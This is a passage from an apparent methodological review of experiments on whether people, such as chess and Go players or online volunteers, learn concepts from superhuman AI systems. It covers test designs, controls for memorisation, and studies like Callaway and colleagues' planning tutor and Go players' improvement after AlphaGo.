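If eight players do this with four puzzles per concept in each test, each half contains 192 puzzle attempts before the lesson and 192 after it.

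| | Pre-test | Post-test | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taught concepts | 48 solved (25%) | 90 solved (47%) | 22 points |
| Untaught concepts | 48 solved (25%) | 71 solved (37%) | 12 points |

The *difference in differences* is the rise on taught concepts minus the rise on untaught ones:

$$(47-25)-(37-25)=22-12=10$$

The teaching therefore accounts for the other 10 points, if the taught concepts would otherwise have risen by the same 12 points. The taught rates here are the same as in the grandmaster experiment, but nobody knows what the second row would have been in that experiment.

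The experimenter should randomly choose half of the concepts to teach, separately for each player. Some players are then taught a given concept and others aren't, so an easy concept can't consistently favour either the taught or the untaught set. *Chrysalis* (2025) used a similar swap to compare two ways of learning with AI. Each student taught an AI agent about one topic and received AI tutoring on another, and the topics were swapped between two groups. But as the paper lists the steps, tutoring always came second, so the tutored topic was fresher in students' minds when they took the final quiz. Swapping the topics can't correct for that.

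The subtraction may also remove a real benefit, because people, like AlphaZero's student networks, may get better at chess in general from lessons on one concept. To measure this, the experimenter could add a group that takes both tests without any lesson. If that group's score rose from 25% to 32%, practice would account for 7 points of the original 22, general benefits of the lesson for 5, and learning the particular concepts for 10.

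The main drawback is the time testing takes. Twelve concepts with eight puzzles each make 96 puzzles. At ten minutes per puzzle, that is 16 hours of testing, compared with four hours for a grandmaster with three concepts in the original experiment. Using two puzzles per concept in each test would cut the 16 hours to eight, but make each concept's score very rough.

### Staggering the lessons

An experimenter can also teach every concept, but at different times. This is a *multiple-baseline design*. The experimenter keeps testing all the concepts with new items and checks whether each score rises only after the lesson on that concept. These invented scores, averaged over several players, show the pattern to hope for:

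| | Sessions 1–5 | Sessions 6–10 | Sessions 11–15 | Sessions 16–20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept A, taught after session 5 | 25% | 45% | 47% | 46% |
| Concept B, taught after session 10 | 24% | 27% | 48% | 47% |
| Concept C, taught after session 15 | 26% | 28% | 30% | 49% |

The slow rise in C before its lesson looks like an effect of practice. The jumps are harder to explain without the lessons, because any other cause would have to act three times, each time just after the matching lesson. If players had merely become suspicious of natural moves, B and C should have jumped right after A's lesson.

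The design suits learning because learning is hard to undo. A researcher can stop some treatments to see whether the effect disappears, but can't make a grandmaster forget a concept. *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* quotes the original proposal for the design, which recommends it for such irreversible changes. Every participant also eventually gets every lesson, which may make experts easier to recruit.

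Slocum, Pinkelman and colleagues (2022), in *Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple-Baseline Design Variations*, explain that the lessons should be far enough apart, in both days and test sessions, that no single influence could plausibly cause two of the jumps. Some influences build up over days, some over test sessions, and others arrive on a particular date.

Comparing taught with untaught concepts works only if the lesson affects a single concept and outside influences affect all of them. Either assumption can fail. Learning A may help with B, and B's score then rises before B is taught, which looks like an outside influence. Or a player may happen to meet A's idea in a tournament game just after the lesson, which would affect A but not B or C. Slocum and colleagues therefore put more weight on seeing the jump repeated at each planned time.

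For the same reason, they argue that participants don't need to start at the same time. Separate start dates would be convenient for grandmasters with full tournament calendars. This view was once unpopular, but *Revisiting an Analysis of Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple Baseline Designs* (Slocum, Joslyn and colleagues, 2022) reports that four of five expert commentaries accepted such designs as strong.

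The experimenter should not use the scores to decide when to start teaching. If teaching starts after an unusually bad session, scores will almost certainly rise because of regression to the mean. *Remote delivery of culturally adapted prevent-teach-reinforce for families with Chinese American families*, a study of parent training, avoided this by drawing the starting points at random beforehand. The earliest families started after six or seven sessions, the next after eight or nine, and the last after ten or eleven. The paper also cites a US standard that requires at least five measurements in each phase. Testing three concepts with one puzzle per concept in each of 20 sessions would meet that standard and take 60 puzzles, or about ten hours.

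### Comparing gains or adjusting for the pre-test

With a taught group and a control group, there are three common ways to use the scores. All of them fit the same equation, where "taught" is 1 for people who had the lesson and 0 for everyone else:

$$\text{post-test} = a + b \times \text{pre-test} + \tau \times \text{taught}$$

The number τ is the estimated effect of the lesson. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* explains that comparing gains sets *b* to 1 and comparing only the post-tests sets *b* to 0. *Analysis of covariance*, or ANCOVA, estimates *b* from the data.

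Suppose the taught group happens to start lower, at 37% against the other group's 43%, and then scores 50% against 45%. Comparing only the post-tests gives an effect of 5 points. Comparing the gains, 13 points and 2 points, gives an effect of 11. If *b* is 0.5, ANCOVA gives 8. If the lesson had no effect, a group that started 6 points behind by chance should be only about 3 points behind on the second test, so comparing gains counts some regression to the mean as an effect of the lesson.

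In *StudentBench*, chance produced a gap like this on the quantitative test, where students with human tutors started at 45% and untutored students at 53%. Across both tests, adjusting for starting scores and test section reduced the average gain with human tutors from 15.6 to 14.9 points.

ANCOVA is also more precise than comparing gains. If the two tests are equally variable and correlate at 0.5, gains are as noisy as post-test scores alone, while ANCOVA cuts the unexplained variance by a quarter. With a lower correlation, subtracting the pre-test adds more noise than it removes. Tests with only a few puzzles per concept will probably correlate weakly, so comparing gains on them is a poor choice.

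When groups are randomly assigned, researchers should therefore usually adjust for the pre-test, using ANCOVA, but they can still report the gains, which are easier to understand. The choice is harder without random assignment because, as *The Ancova model for comparing two groups* stresses, the two methods test different things. Comparing gains shows whether the groups changed by the same amount on average. ANCOVA shows whether people in different groups who had the same pre-test score differed on the post-test.

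Imagine an experimenter teaches grandmasters and uses club players as the control group. A grandmaster and a club player both score 40% on the pre-test. The grandmaster was probably unlucky and the club player lucky, so the grandmaster should do better next time even if the lesson is useless. ANCOVA would count this as an effect of the lesson. Comparing gains would avoid that error only if both groups would have changed equally without the lesson, which is doubtful for such different players.

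### Choosing items and time limits

Counterbalancing works better if the two item sets are already close in difficulty. For *StudentBench*, exam writers and tutors paired every pre-test question with a post-test question of the same format, subtopic and difficulty label. Other question writers reviewed the difficulty, and the team replaced seven pairs with harder ones. This method is reasonable for a familiar exam, but it relies on experts' guesses about what students find hard.

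*Pilot solvers*, who try the items but don't take part in the experiment, can be used to estimate how difficult the items are. Small pilots give imprecise estimates. If 12 out of 30 people solve a puzzle, the true solve rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 58%. A pilot with 30 people can help balance the difficulty of whole sets of puzzles, but it is too small to match individual puzzles closely.

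*Item response models* make better use of the same answers. The simplest one gives each person an ability θ and each item a difficulty *d*:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-d)}}$$

A person whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The model puts people and items on one scale, so not everyone has to try every item, and a strong group of pilot solvers doesn't make the items look easy. Chess puzzle ratings use the same kind of curve in different units.

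Positions from AlphaZero's games are especially hard to rate for difficulty. Puzzle sites mostly collect short tactical wins, so their ratings may be a poor guide to how hard it is to find a quiet move like 21.Qd2. Club players could try the positions, but if they all fail, the experimenter learns only that the puzzles are hard. Other grandmasters would be the best pilot solvers, but the experiment also needs them as participants.

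The tests should also be neither so easy nor so hard that scores can't change. A player who scores 100% on the pre-test can't score higher afterward, which is a *ceiling effect*. At the *floor*, a score of 0% may mean that the puzzles are slightly too hard or far too hard. *StudentBench* accepted only students who answered 5 to 24 of 27 questions correctly on the quantitative pre-test, or 4 to 24 on the verbal one, which excluded over 600 sessions. Such limits select people partly by luck, so some regression to the mean follows, but the control group had to meet the same limits.

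Using an earlier screening test doesn't completely solve this. Campbell and Stanley note that scores from a screening test usually correlate more strongly with a pre-test taken soon afterwards than with a post-test months later. People chosen for low scores will therefore have moved closer to the average by the post-test, which looks like a gain.

Both tests need the same time limit, and the experimenter should record the time spent on each item. *StudentBench* counted unanswered questions as wrong, so a student who had only learned to work faster could score higher. In chess, more time on a puzzle allows deeper calculation. A time limit for each puzzle, rather than for the whole test, would stop players from using time saved on easy positions to work on strange ones.

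### Fixing the analysis in advance

These choices allow even well-meaning researchers to find a result they like. In *Statistical analysis of two arm randomized pre-post designs with one post-treatment measurement*, Wan (2021) discusses six common ways to analyse randomised experiments with a pre-test and a post-test, and notes that the published advice often conflicts.

The choice of analysis can change the conclusion. In the main analysis of *StudentBench*, AI and human tutoring were statistically equivalent on the quantitative test. An alternative analysis did not establish equivalence. It used gains without adjusting for pre-test scores or test form, and it handled students who shared a tutor differently. The paper reports both results and notes that the quantitative finding depends on the statistical model.

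*Preregistration* means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. For a chess experiment, the plan should name the concepts, the puzzles in each set and the moves that count as correct, which are easier to specify when a computer can prove the best move. It should also state the time limits, the rules for excluding people or flawed puzzles, and the one comparison that will decide the main question. Researchers can still explore the data if they label those results as exploratory. For example, if the score on one concept rises from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4, they can test that concept on new players with new puzzles.

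## How can a test tell a learned concept from remembered examples?

A player can solve a new puzzle from memory if it is close enough to an old one. So even if scores rise more from pre-test to post-test than a control group's do, people may have remembered examples rather than learned the concept. Whether a test can distinguish the two depends on how its puzzles differ from the taught ones.

### Passing without the concept

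A *near-duplicate* is a test item that differs from a taught one only in ways that don't affect the answer. Puzzles taken from real games can easily include near-duplicates, since two positions a move or two apart share most of their pieces and often the same idea. If two of a concept's eight puzzles are near-duplicates, splitting the puzzles at random into two sets of four still has a 4 in 7 chance of putting one in the lesson and the other in the post-test.

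Test items may also share a surface feature with the taught ones. If every solution for a concept happens to be a quiet queen move, a player can score well by looking for such moves without learning the concept. One of the language models that Press and Golubev tested made this kind of mistake when it proposed a rule about which squares the two queens stood on.

Participants may also already know an item that they haven't seen in the experiment. Jacobs reports in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* that chess masters often play the first 10 to 20 moves of a game from memory, using lines they have checked with engines. A puzzle from a popular opening may therefore test a grandmaster's memory of those lines rather than the concept. The AlphaZero puzzle with the bishop move to g5 came at White's ninth move, early enough to be part of a memorized line, although the grandmaster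 who tried it chose a different move.

### Finding near-duplicates

An experimenter can catch most near-duplicates before the test, though some are disguised by symmetry. Rotating or reflecting a Go board gives eight versions of the same position, and a chess problem stays the same if White and Black swap roles and the board turns round. A program should undo these changes, then count the squares on which each test position differs from each taught one. It is also safer to keep all positions from the same game or opening line in the same set. To find items that participants may already know, the experimenter can search databases of games and puzzles, and ask participants after the test which positions they recognised.

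If a test position differs from a studied one on only a few squares, a player may be able to solve it from memory, but the small difference doesn't prove it. In the AlphaZero puzzle, White's queen trade was good if Black's pawn stood on h6 and losing if it stood on h7. Those positions differ on two squares but require opposite decisions, so a player who had only remembered one of them would get the other wrong.

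A more direct check is to measure how well copying would do. For each test item, a program finds the most similar taught item and gives the same answer. Suppose the program gets 9 out of 20 right, while untaught players average 5. A taught group that averages 9 has done no better than the program, even though it scored 20 percentage points higher than the untaught players. The experimenter can run the same check with crude rules, such as always retreating the queen, and replace test items until none of these shortcuts scores well.

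### Items on which memory and the rule disagree

The best test items are those where remembering an example leads to a different answer than understanding the concept. Suppose a lesson teaches players to capture the piece that guards a key square. In the example, a black knight on f6 guards d5, and the solution is to capture that knight. The experimenter builds a test position that looks almost the same, but with a bishop on f6, which doesn't guard d5, and a knight on b6, which does. Players who understand the concept will capture the knight on b6, while those who only remember the example will capture the bishop on f6.

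Wrong answers to items like this also help estimate how many players copied the example, which a count of correct answers would not show. Suppose 55% of taught players capture on b6, 30% capture on f6 and 15% do something else. If only 10% of untaught players capture on f6, the lesson has probably led about a fifth of the taught players to copy the example.

Li, Bianchi and colleagues' follow-up puzzles in Connect Four and Othello worked the same way. Foils instead test whether people know where the concept fails. Both kinds of item need checking with an engine, because moving a single piece can create a better move unrelated to the lesson.

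### A ladder of tests

Test items can differ from the lesson by a little or a lot. The table lists the main possibilities in rough order of that difference, for experiments in which a control group also takes every test.

| Test | If the taught group does better | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same items | People remember the answers | They took in little of the lesson |
| New items of the same kind | They can use something from the lesson on unseen cases, perhaps only a surface feature | They may have memorised answers |
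| The same structure in different dress | They don't depend on the familiar look | They learned a surface feature, or didn't notice that the idea applied |
| Harder versions | They can use the idea when it takes more steps | They may have the idea but be unable to carry it out |
| A different domain | They recognise the idea without the usual cues | Very little, since people often fail here with ideas they know well |

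Passing is stronger evidence that someone has learned a concept than failing is that they haven't, especially for tests near the bottom of the table. A player who has learned one of AlphaZero's ideas may miss it in a harder position because of a calculation error six moves later. Some chess concepts may not hold in any other domain, and a far-transfer test of those would be unfair. Changing a problem's surface features is usually easier to arrange. The experimenter can swap the colours or use positions from Chess960, which Jacobs calls freestyle chess and says makes memorised engine lines largely useless.

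Gains tend to shrink when a test differs more from the lesson or comes longer after it. Jian Li (2026), in *The causal effects of artificial intelligence use on metacognition*, compared the same learners when a tutoring system had recently helped them and when it hadn't. In the model's units, help was associated with a gain of 0.052 on new questions about the same skill, 0.021 after a change of topic and 0.017 after seven days. Learners partly chose when to get help, so these figures don't isolate its effect. The topic-change measure is also loose, because it counts any correct answer on a different topic, even if the earlier lesson was no use there.

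Researchers can also give any test in the table after a delay. The delayed test needs new items and, ideally, people who haven't taken the immediate test, because taking a test is practice. The control group also has to take the test after the delay, because retention means that the taught group still scores higher than the control group, whether or not its own score has changed.

### A tutor that taught a planning strategy

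*Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the most thorough sets of transfer tests for a machine-derived concept. The researchers used a computer to find the best way to plan in a simple game and built an automatic tutor to teach it. They then tested people on new games, a harder game, the harder game a day later, and a task about hotels. The participants were online volunteers rather than experts, and the strategy is much simpler than those AlphaZero uses in chess.

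In the game, called Web of Cash, a player moves a spider from the centre of a web to its edge in three steps. The spider goes left, up or right, then straight on, then turns left or right, so there are six routes. Each location holds a gain or a loss, which the player can uncover beforehand for $1 of game money per click. The first step is worth −4, −2, +2 or +4, the second −8, −4, +4 or +8, and the last −48, −24, +24 or +48.

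The best strategy is to look at the ends of the routes first and go as soon as one of them shows +48. The first two steps can raise or lower a route's total by at most 12, so a route ending at +48 brings in at least 36, and a route ending at +24 brings in at most 36. Another route ending at +48 might be slightly better, but the expected improvement isn't worth the fees. About 82% of webs have at least one +48, and looking for it takes 3.3 clicks on average. If no end is clearly best, the player works backward from the tied ones.

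Callaway and colleagues had the computer derive this strategy by treating planning as a series of choices. For each state of knowledge *b* (what the player has uncovered so far) and each possible next step *c* (a click, or stopping to move), it calculated *Q(b,c)*, the expected final score if the player takes that step and plans perfectly afterwards. The cost of a poor step is then

$$\text{loss}(b,c)=\max_{c'}Q(b,c')-Q(b,c)$$

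If the best available click leads to an expected score of 30 and the player's click leads to 27, the loss is 3. After each poor step, the tutor made the player wait two seconds plus a time proportional to the loss, and highlighted the locations worth clicking. Moving the spider without any planning led to a 42-second wait.

Callaway and colleagues compared this *planning feedback* with *move feedback* and with practice without feedback. Move feedback also used waits but was only about the spider's first move ("You should have moved left"). In the first experiment, 151 people played ten practice webs in one of these three conditions and then twenty test webs without help.

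A remembered answer is almost useless in this test because the game draws the twelve rewards afresh for each web. There are about 16.8 million possible arrangements, and the best route in one web has roughly a one-in-six chance of being the best in the next. This may also be why move feedback didn't help. It showed players which way would have been best in a web they would never see again, but not where to look in the next one.

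The table shows average relative scores, where 0 is choosing a route at random and 100 is optimal play. The last column compares planning feedback with no feedback.

| Test | Planning feedback | Move feedback | No feedback | Effect size (d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New webs | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 | 0.59 |
| Harder flight-planning game | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 0.44 |
| Flight-planning game 24 hours later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 | 0.69 |
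| Road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 | 0.18 |

Each row comes from a different experiment with different people, so the fair comparisons are within rows. For the two later tasks, which lack an exact optimum, Callaway and colleagues set the 100 mark at the score of a strategy much like the one they taught. That choice affects how high the scores are, but not which group did best.

Success on new webs could still come from a habit of clicking the outermost circles in a familiar picture. The second experiment, with 297 people, made this explanation less likely. It used the same practice session but tested people on routing an aeroplane through a network of airports. Routes had five steps instead of three, each click cost three times as much, and rewards no longer came from a short list of values. As before, the last step mattered most. The taught group was 17 points ahead of both other groups. A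 failure would have been difficult to interpret, because the game was both harder and different in appearance.

The third experiment repeated this with 24 hours between practice and test. Of the 297 people who started, 248 came back, and dropout rates were similar across the three groups, between 15.8% and 17.5%. The taught group scored 24 points higher than the group that practised without feedback. It also scored higher than the taught group tested immediately in the second experiment (81.2 against 74.6), but the confidence intervals overlap, so this isn't evidence that the strategy improved overnight. Nobody had seen the flight-planning game before the delayed test, so people can't have maintained the skill by practising on that game. But a day is a short delay for testing a skill that is supposed to be useful in life, and the instructions began with a reminder of how the game worked.

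### The road trip

For the hardest test of transfer, participants planned a cheap road trip that had to end in a city with an airport. They worked under time pressure, typing city names into a search engine to look up hotel prices. Hotels in airport cities cost $100, $320, $350 or $380, and hotels elsewhere cost $130 to $145, so it again made sense to start from the end of the trip. Participants weren't told about this pattern.

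The taught group scored 52.2, compared with 43.9 for the group that practiced without feedback (p = 0.023, preregistered one-tailed test). A fourth group, which had watched a video about making plans instead of playing Web of Cash, scored 42.4. The taught group scored only 3.4 points higher than the group that received feedback on its moves, and this difference was not statistically significant. So the experiment gives modest evidence that the tutor's lessons carried over to another domain, but no good evidence that they carried over better than feedback on moves.

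The participants also had help making the connection. After practice, Callaway and colleagues told them that the game was a metaphor for life and asked how its lesson might apply to planning a road trip. The researchers think the result is probably an upper limit on real-world transfer, because both tasks were part of one online session. In everyday life, people usually face a problem without a recent lesson or a prompt to connect the two.

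The main article also doesn't account for 305 of the people recruited. Callaway and colleagues recruited 1,380 people and the four groups add up to 963, but the article mentions excluding only 112, because they may have taken part before. If the other 305 dropped out at different rates across the groups, this could matter for an effect as small as 0.18.

### What the clicks revealed

Scores show how well people did but not how they did it. Callaway and colleagues could also see how players planned, because players had to click on a location to find out what was there. Recording such steps is called *process tracing*. A player who clicks first on the end of a route is planning backward, and one who clicks first next to the spider is planning forward, even if both then choose the same route.

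On the new webs, people who had received planning feedback started with the end of a route in 97.7% of trials, compared with 66.1% for people who had received no feedback and 64.5% for those who had received move feedback. So the tutor changed the behaviour it was meant to change.

To find out whether this explained the higher scores, the researchers used *mediation analysis*, which splits an effect into the part that runs through a measured change and the remainder. Planning feedback raised the rate of backward planning by 31.6 percentage points, and always planning backward was associated with a score 67.0 points higher than never doing so. That gives 0.316 × 67.0, or about 21 points. The published estimate is 21.9 points (95% confidence interval 12.0 to 33.3), with a remainder of −4.2 points (−13.3 to 4.9). On these figures, backward planning accounts for the tutor's whole benefit.

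The 67 is the weak point, because the researchers randomly assigned the feedback but people chose for themselves whether to plan backward, and those who did may have been more careful in other ways. This isn't a serious worry in Web of Cash, where the rewards show why it helps to start from the end. It's a bigger worry for the road trip, where the analysis again attributed the whole benefit to backward planning. People who had practised without feedback looked up an airport hotel first in 39.4% of trips, against 23.5% for people who had watched the video, yet they scored only 1.5 points higher, so planning backward more often evidently didn't always lead to much better trips.

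Another experiment shows how scores can rise without most people learning the intended strategy. Callaway and colleagues gave all three steps of the web the same possible rewards (−10, −5, +5 and +10). This made the best strategy more complicated, since it involves following up promising routes and knowing when to stop looking. Among 179 people, the average score was 77.2 with planning feedback, 63.0 with move feedback and 59.0 without feedback. But people used a strategy resembling the best one in only 16.8% of trials, up from 0.6%. Even if each of those extra trials had lifted a score from 59 to 100, they would explain only about 7 of the 18 points gained. The rest probably came from simpler improvements in how people searched. A researcher who saw only the scores might have concluded that the tutor had taught the full strategy.

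A sixth experiment, with 417 people, tested the waits and the advice both separately and in combination. Together they raised the average score from 75.8 to 87.5. Waits alone gave 77.7 and advice alone gave 71.8, neither significantly different from no feedback. Callaway and colleagues consider the waits especially important, but on these numbers the combination matters more than either part. The result for advice also raises doubts about lessons that only show people the machine's choice, as the chess lessons did.

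In *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies*, Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022) later extended the method beyond the first click. They describe 79 planning strategies, and their program estimates which one a person was most likely using in each trial. The program allows for slips, since people rarely follow a strategy perfectly, and for strategies that aren't on the list. The record shows one participant changing, trial by trial, from looking only at nearby rewards to checking three final ones.

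Process tracing can miss thinking ahead that people do without clicking, and having to click may change how they think. It could still help in chess, where explanations written afterwards may leave out what a player considered. An experimenter could let players try out moves on a screen and record which lines they look at, and in what order, before and after the lesson.

### Using the strategy where it doesn't help

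In a seventh experiment, Callaway and colleagues moved people to a game in which the taught strategy was neither especially good nor especially bad, and people kept using it. The researchers take this as evidence that the tutor had taught a concrete strategy, because people who had instead learned to study a game's structure would have adapted to the new game.

People's persistence with one particular way of searching is good evidence that they weren't just trying harder or remembering routes. But it also suggests that they hadn't learned why the strategy is useful. Starting from the end helps because distant rewards vary most, and someone who understood that should check whether it is true before using the strategy. Callaway and colleagues conclude that people found it hard to tell where the strategy was useful, and say that researchers should solve this problem before using such tutors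 in the real world.

Whether these people "had the concept" depends on what the concept includes. If it is "look at the ends first", they had learned it well enough to use it in a new game a day later. If it is "look first where the rewards vary most", the seventh experiment suggests that many hadn't. An experimenter should decide which of these the lesson is meant to teach before writing the test. Otherwise the first version is likely to win by default, because it's easier to test. (In an eighth experiment, the researchers found that the training game had to be complex enough to capture the structure of the later task, but that adding further complexity brought smaller and smaller benefits.)

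### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Unlike the online volunteers, who spent minutes with their tutor, professional Go players have spent years studying with programs stronger than any human. Their games are a public record of how their play has changed, but the changes are hard to interpret because nobody gave the players a defined lesson and they memorise a great deal.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The study used KataGo, a free Go program, to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the move the program rated best. The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years, then rose after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs the following year.

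*Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's role in elite play, describes a rough control group of Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new programs. They didn't improve significantly, while players with access did, which suggests that the programs caused the rise. However, TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player, argues in the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that Shin and colleagues' data show only a minimal effect on human play.

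If the players improved, they may just have copied the machine. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched a strong program's choices much more often since 2017, and suggests that people copy the program's solutions and pass them on. The match rate can't show whether a player remembered a move or worked it out, because both count as matches.

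Shin and colleagues therefore looked for improvement where copying should help little. The roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice had also improved, as had replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred sequence. Move quality rose both in the first 20 moves and in moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games differed from every earlier game in the data, so players could hardly have memorised the best move for the whole position.

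These results make pure copying unlikely, but a player could still pass each test by remembering moves. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second choice, or the first choice of another program that the player studied. Professionals can also prepare for an opponent's likely departures from a sequence. And even when a game is new to the database, the player may have explored the same moves at home with a program.

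The 99% figure comes from an exact-match check, which misses near-duplicates. Go players learn *joseki*, standard sequences for one corner of the board, which they can replay even when the other corners look different. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start. In the second game, he followed a known sequence of more than 50 moves without a mistake, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *'Shin-telligence' beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. By then, the players had settled about a quarter of the board. Memorizing a sequence this long could by itself raise the measured quality of moves 21 to 50, even in a game that had never been played before.

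A better check would compare each corner separately with known sequences, after rotating and reflecting it, and would include sequences from both published games and programs' suggestions. The most useful moves would then be those played after every corner has departed from the known sequences. The analysis by Shin and colleagues ends at move 60 because earlier research suggested that people had learned from AI mainly in the opening. Shin Jin-seo's three games lasted 221 to 290 moves, so most of a game can come after the moves studied.

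Shin Jin-seo's first game against KataGo came closer to testing how he played without recall. He had never seen the program's second move, and he said afterwards that it "made all of my preparation over the past month useless", as quoted by Son in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. He lost, but the estimated chance of winning didn't turn against him until move 103. He had kept some of his head start through about a hundred moves of a game he hadn't prepared for, which suggests that his strength didn't depend on memory alone. He then won the other two games, and in the middle of the second he won a fight that he had started. Results from one player and three games can't show how much he had learned from AI or what he had learned.

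Go players describe a mixture of memory and understanding. In Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, '공존'에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 '동행'이 답이다* (2026), Shin Jin-seo says that top players have memorised most of the program's best moves, but that those who make the moves their own get the best results. An official of the Korean Go association told Segye Ilbo, in *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… 'AI 스승'에 대국 공부*, that players often leave the program's sequence because they can't fully follow it, and that fights in the centre of the board often begin at that point.

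In Michelle Kim's 2026 MIT Technology Review article on Go players, excerpted in Matovic's forum thread *Article* (2026), the Go professor Nam Chi-hyung says that top players haven't yet worked out the general principles behind AI moves. One professional says that learning from the program is more about developing a gut feeling than reasoning through each move. Players who learn this way could still pass every test on the ladder. But the Go studies measure the overall quality of moves and don't follow any particular idea from the program to the player.

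A researcher could use existing games to test whether players have learned a concept or only remember examples. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* draws on 31,559 games between humans since 2016. The researcher could pick one idea that appears in a program's play, find positions where that idea and the nearest known sequence call for different moves, and check which move professionals choose.

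## Would people have found the concept without the machine?

A Go professional who can use an idea in any position might have reached it through ordinary study anyway. Transfer tests can't rule this out, because they only measure what people know now. An experimenter also needs a comparison group that worked without the machine, which can be set up in several ways.

### What each comparison group credits

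Suppose four randomly assigned groups of chess players take the same test on unseen positions. The first group hasn't studied and scores 30%. The second has practised on ordinary positions for an hour and scores 34%. The third has spent the hour on positions the machine selected, together with the machine's moves, and scores 46%. The fourth has studied the same positions and moves with the machine's explanation and scores 52%.

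The last group's lead is 22, 18 or 6 points, depending on the comparison.

| Comparison group | Lead of the fully taught group | What the lead credits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No study | 22 points | The whole lesson, including an hour of practice |
| Practice without the machine | 18 points | Everything the machine supplied |
| Self-study of the machine's examples | 6 points | The explanation alone |

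The formula for the explanatory effect, E_ex, uses the last row. This makes it a strict test of an explanation, but the machine still influences the self-study group. If the machine chose or solved the examples, it had already given the group much of the help they needed to find the concept before anyone explained anything.

AlphaZero's lessons contained no words to remove, so a chess experiment could instead remove its moves, giving one group the same positions for the same hour without them. If that group did as well on new positions as the group that saw the moves, the selection of positions would explain the improvement. If it did no better than players who had practised on ordinary positions, the moves themselves would matter.

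A group that has no contact with the machine also has a *discovery rate*, the share of its members who find the concept unaided. Average scores can hide the discovery rate. In the example, the practice group's 34% could mean that everyone improved slightly, or that one player in fifteen found the concept and scored 90% while the rest stayed at 30%.

### A disguised grandparent

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) compared people who received a rule from Metagol, a program that learns logical rules, with people who had to work from examples. In their slides, Muggleton and colleagues call the result the first demonstration of Michie's ultra-strong learning. Ai and colleagues repeat the claim in later papers, but Muggleton co-authored those too.

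The task looked like chemistry. Participants saw facts about two types of link, q1 and q2. For example, q1(ab,ac) means that a q1 link leads from ab to ac. They also saw which pairs of items had a property called "exo" and which didn't. The rule was that X and Y have the property if a link of either type leads from X to some third item, and a link of either type leads from that item to Y.

If q1 means "is the father of" and q2 means "is the mother of", the rule defines a familiar concept, grandparent.

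In one condition, people had to work out the rule from examples and then apply it, while in the other they only had to apply the rule that Metagol had learned. Muggleton and colleagues report that people couldn't learn the rule from the examples but applied Metagol's version correctly, and that the difference was statistically significant. They conclude that some concepts are hard for people to learn from examples but easy to understand from an abstract explanation.

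The result is good evidence that the rule helped, but applying a definition is easier than learning one. A person can follow a written rule correctly and still be unable to reconstruct it the next day. The participants may also have been unusually good at reading rules. The slides describe 43 cognitive science undergraduates with a good background in Prolog, the language Metagol's rules are written in, although this description appears beside the results of a different task, on family relations.

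In that other task, people understood the logical rules less well when the rules were complex or used meaningless names for relations, and better when they recognised the relation. Someone who recognises a rule as the definition of "grandparent" will probably apply it well, but hasn't learned the concept from the machine.

The chemistry task also shows that people can fail to find a concept they already have. The students had known since childhood what a grandparent is, but they didn't see the same structure in a list of invented chemicals. Their failure shows that they needed help with this task, not that the concept was new to them.

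### Merging fruit

In the merge sort experiment, Ai and colleagues varied the machine's explanation and the order of the lessons. Participants had to arrange fruits by weight without seeing the weights, using a balance that compared two fruits at a time. Merging combines two rows that are already in order. The simplest way is to compare the lightest remaining fruit in each row, take the lighter one and repeat. Merge sort arranges a jumbled row by merging small pieces into larger ones.

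Half of the participants learned merging before sorting, and the other half learned sorting first. Within each half, some saw explanations of merging based on rules that the machine had learned. These explanations showed the comparisons behind a correct and an incorrect answer. The others found out whether they had answered correctly, but saw blank boxes instead of explanations. Nobody received an explanation of sorting, so the explanations could improve sorting only if participants applied what they had learned about merging.

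The researchers recruited 124 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the 79 who scored within one standard deviation of the average on a set of abstract pattern puzzles (about 49% to 82%). They used these puzzles as a pre-test because a pre-test on sorting would have interfered with the order of the lessons. Since everyone did the puzzles before the teaching, this selection shouldn't favour any group, but the results apply only to people with middling scores.

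Learning merging first led to better sorting (p = .001). The explanations had no significant effect on sorting or merging, and they didn't increase the benefit of learning merging first. Ai and colleagues had predicted that the explanations wouldn't help with merging, and they consider this confirmed. But with about 40 people on each side of the comparison, a 95% confidence interval would extend roughly 0.44 standard deviations either way, so they could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

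Recency could explain even the benefit of the lesson order. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who learned merging first had just finished their sorting practice, while the others had practised merging between their sorting practice and the test. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that recency effects are hard to eliminate from this design.

The sorting score also doesn't measure merge sort's main advantage, which is that it needs fewer comparisons than simpler methods on long rows. The score compares a person's final row with the correct one, using a rank correlation that ranges from 0 to 1 after an adjustment for reversed rows. For example, the order 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 scores 0.657. A patient person with a balance can therefore get a perfect score without using merge sort.

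Ai and colleagues therefore also studied how people sorted. They recorded which fruits each person compared and in what order, then matched these records to 24 versions of known algorithms. The table shows the algorithm the paper highlights in each group. In quick sort, a person picks one fruit and divides the others into lighter and heavier ones. In insertion sort, they place each fruit in turn into a growing ordered row. Dictionary sort is the same, except that they find each fruit's place by repeatedly halving the row.

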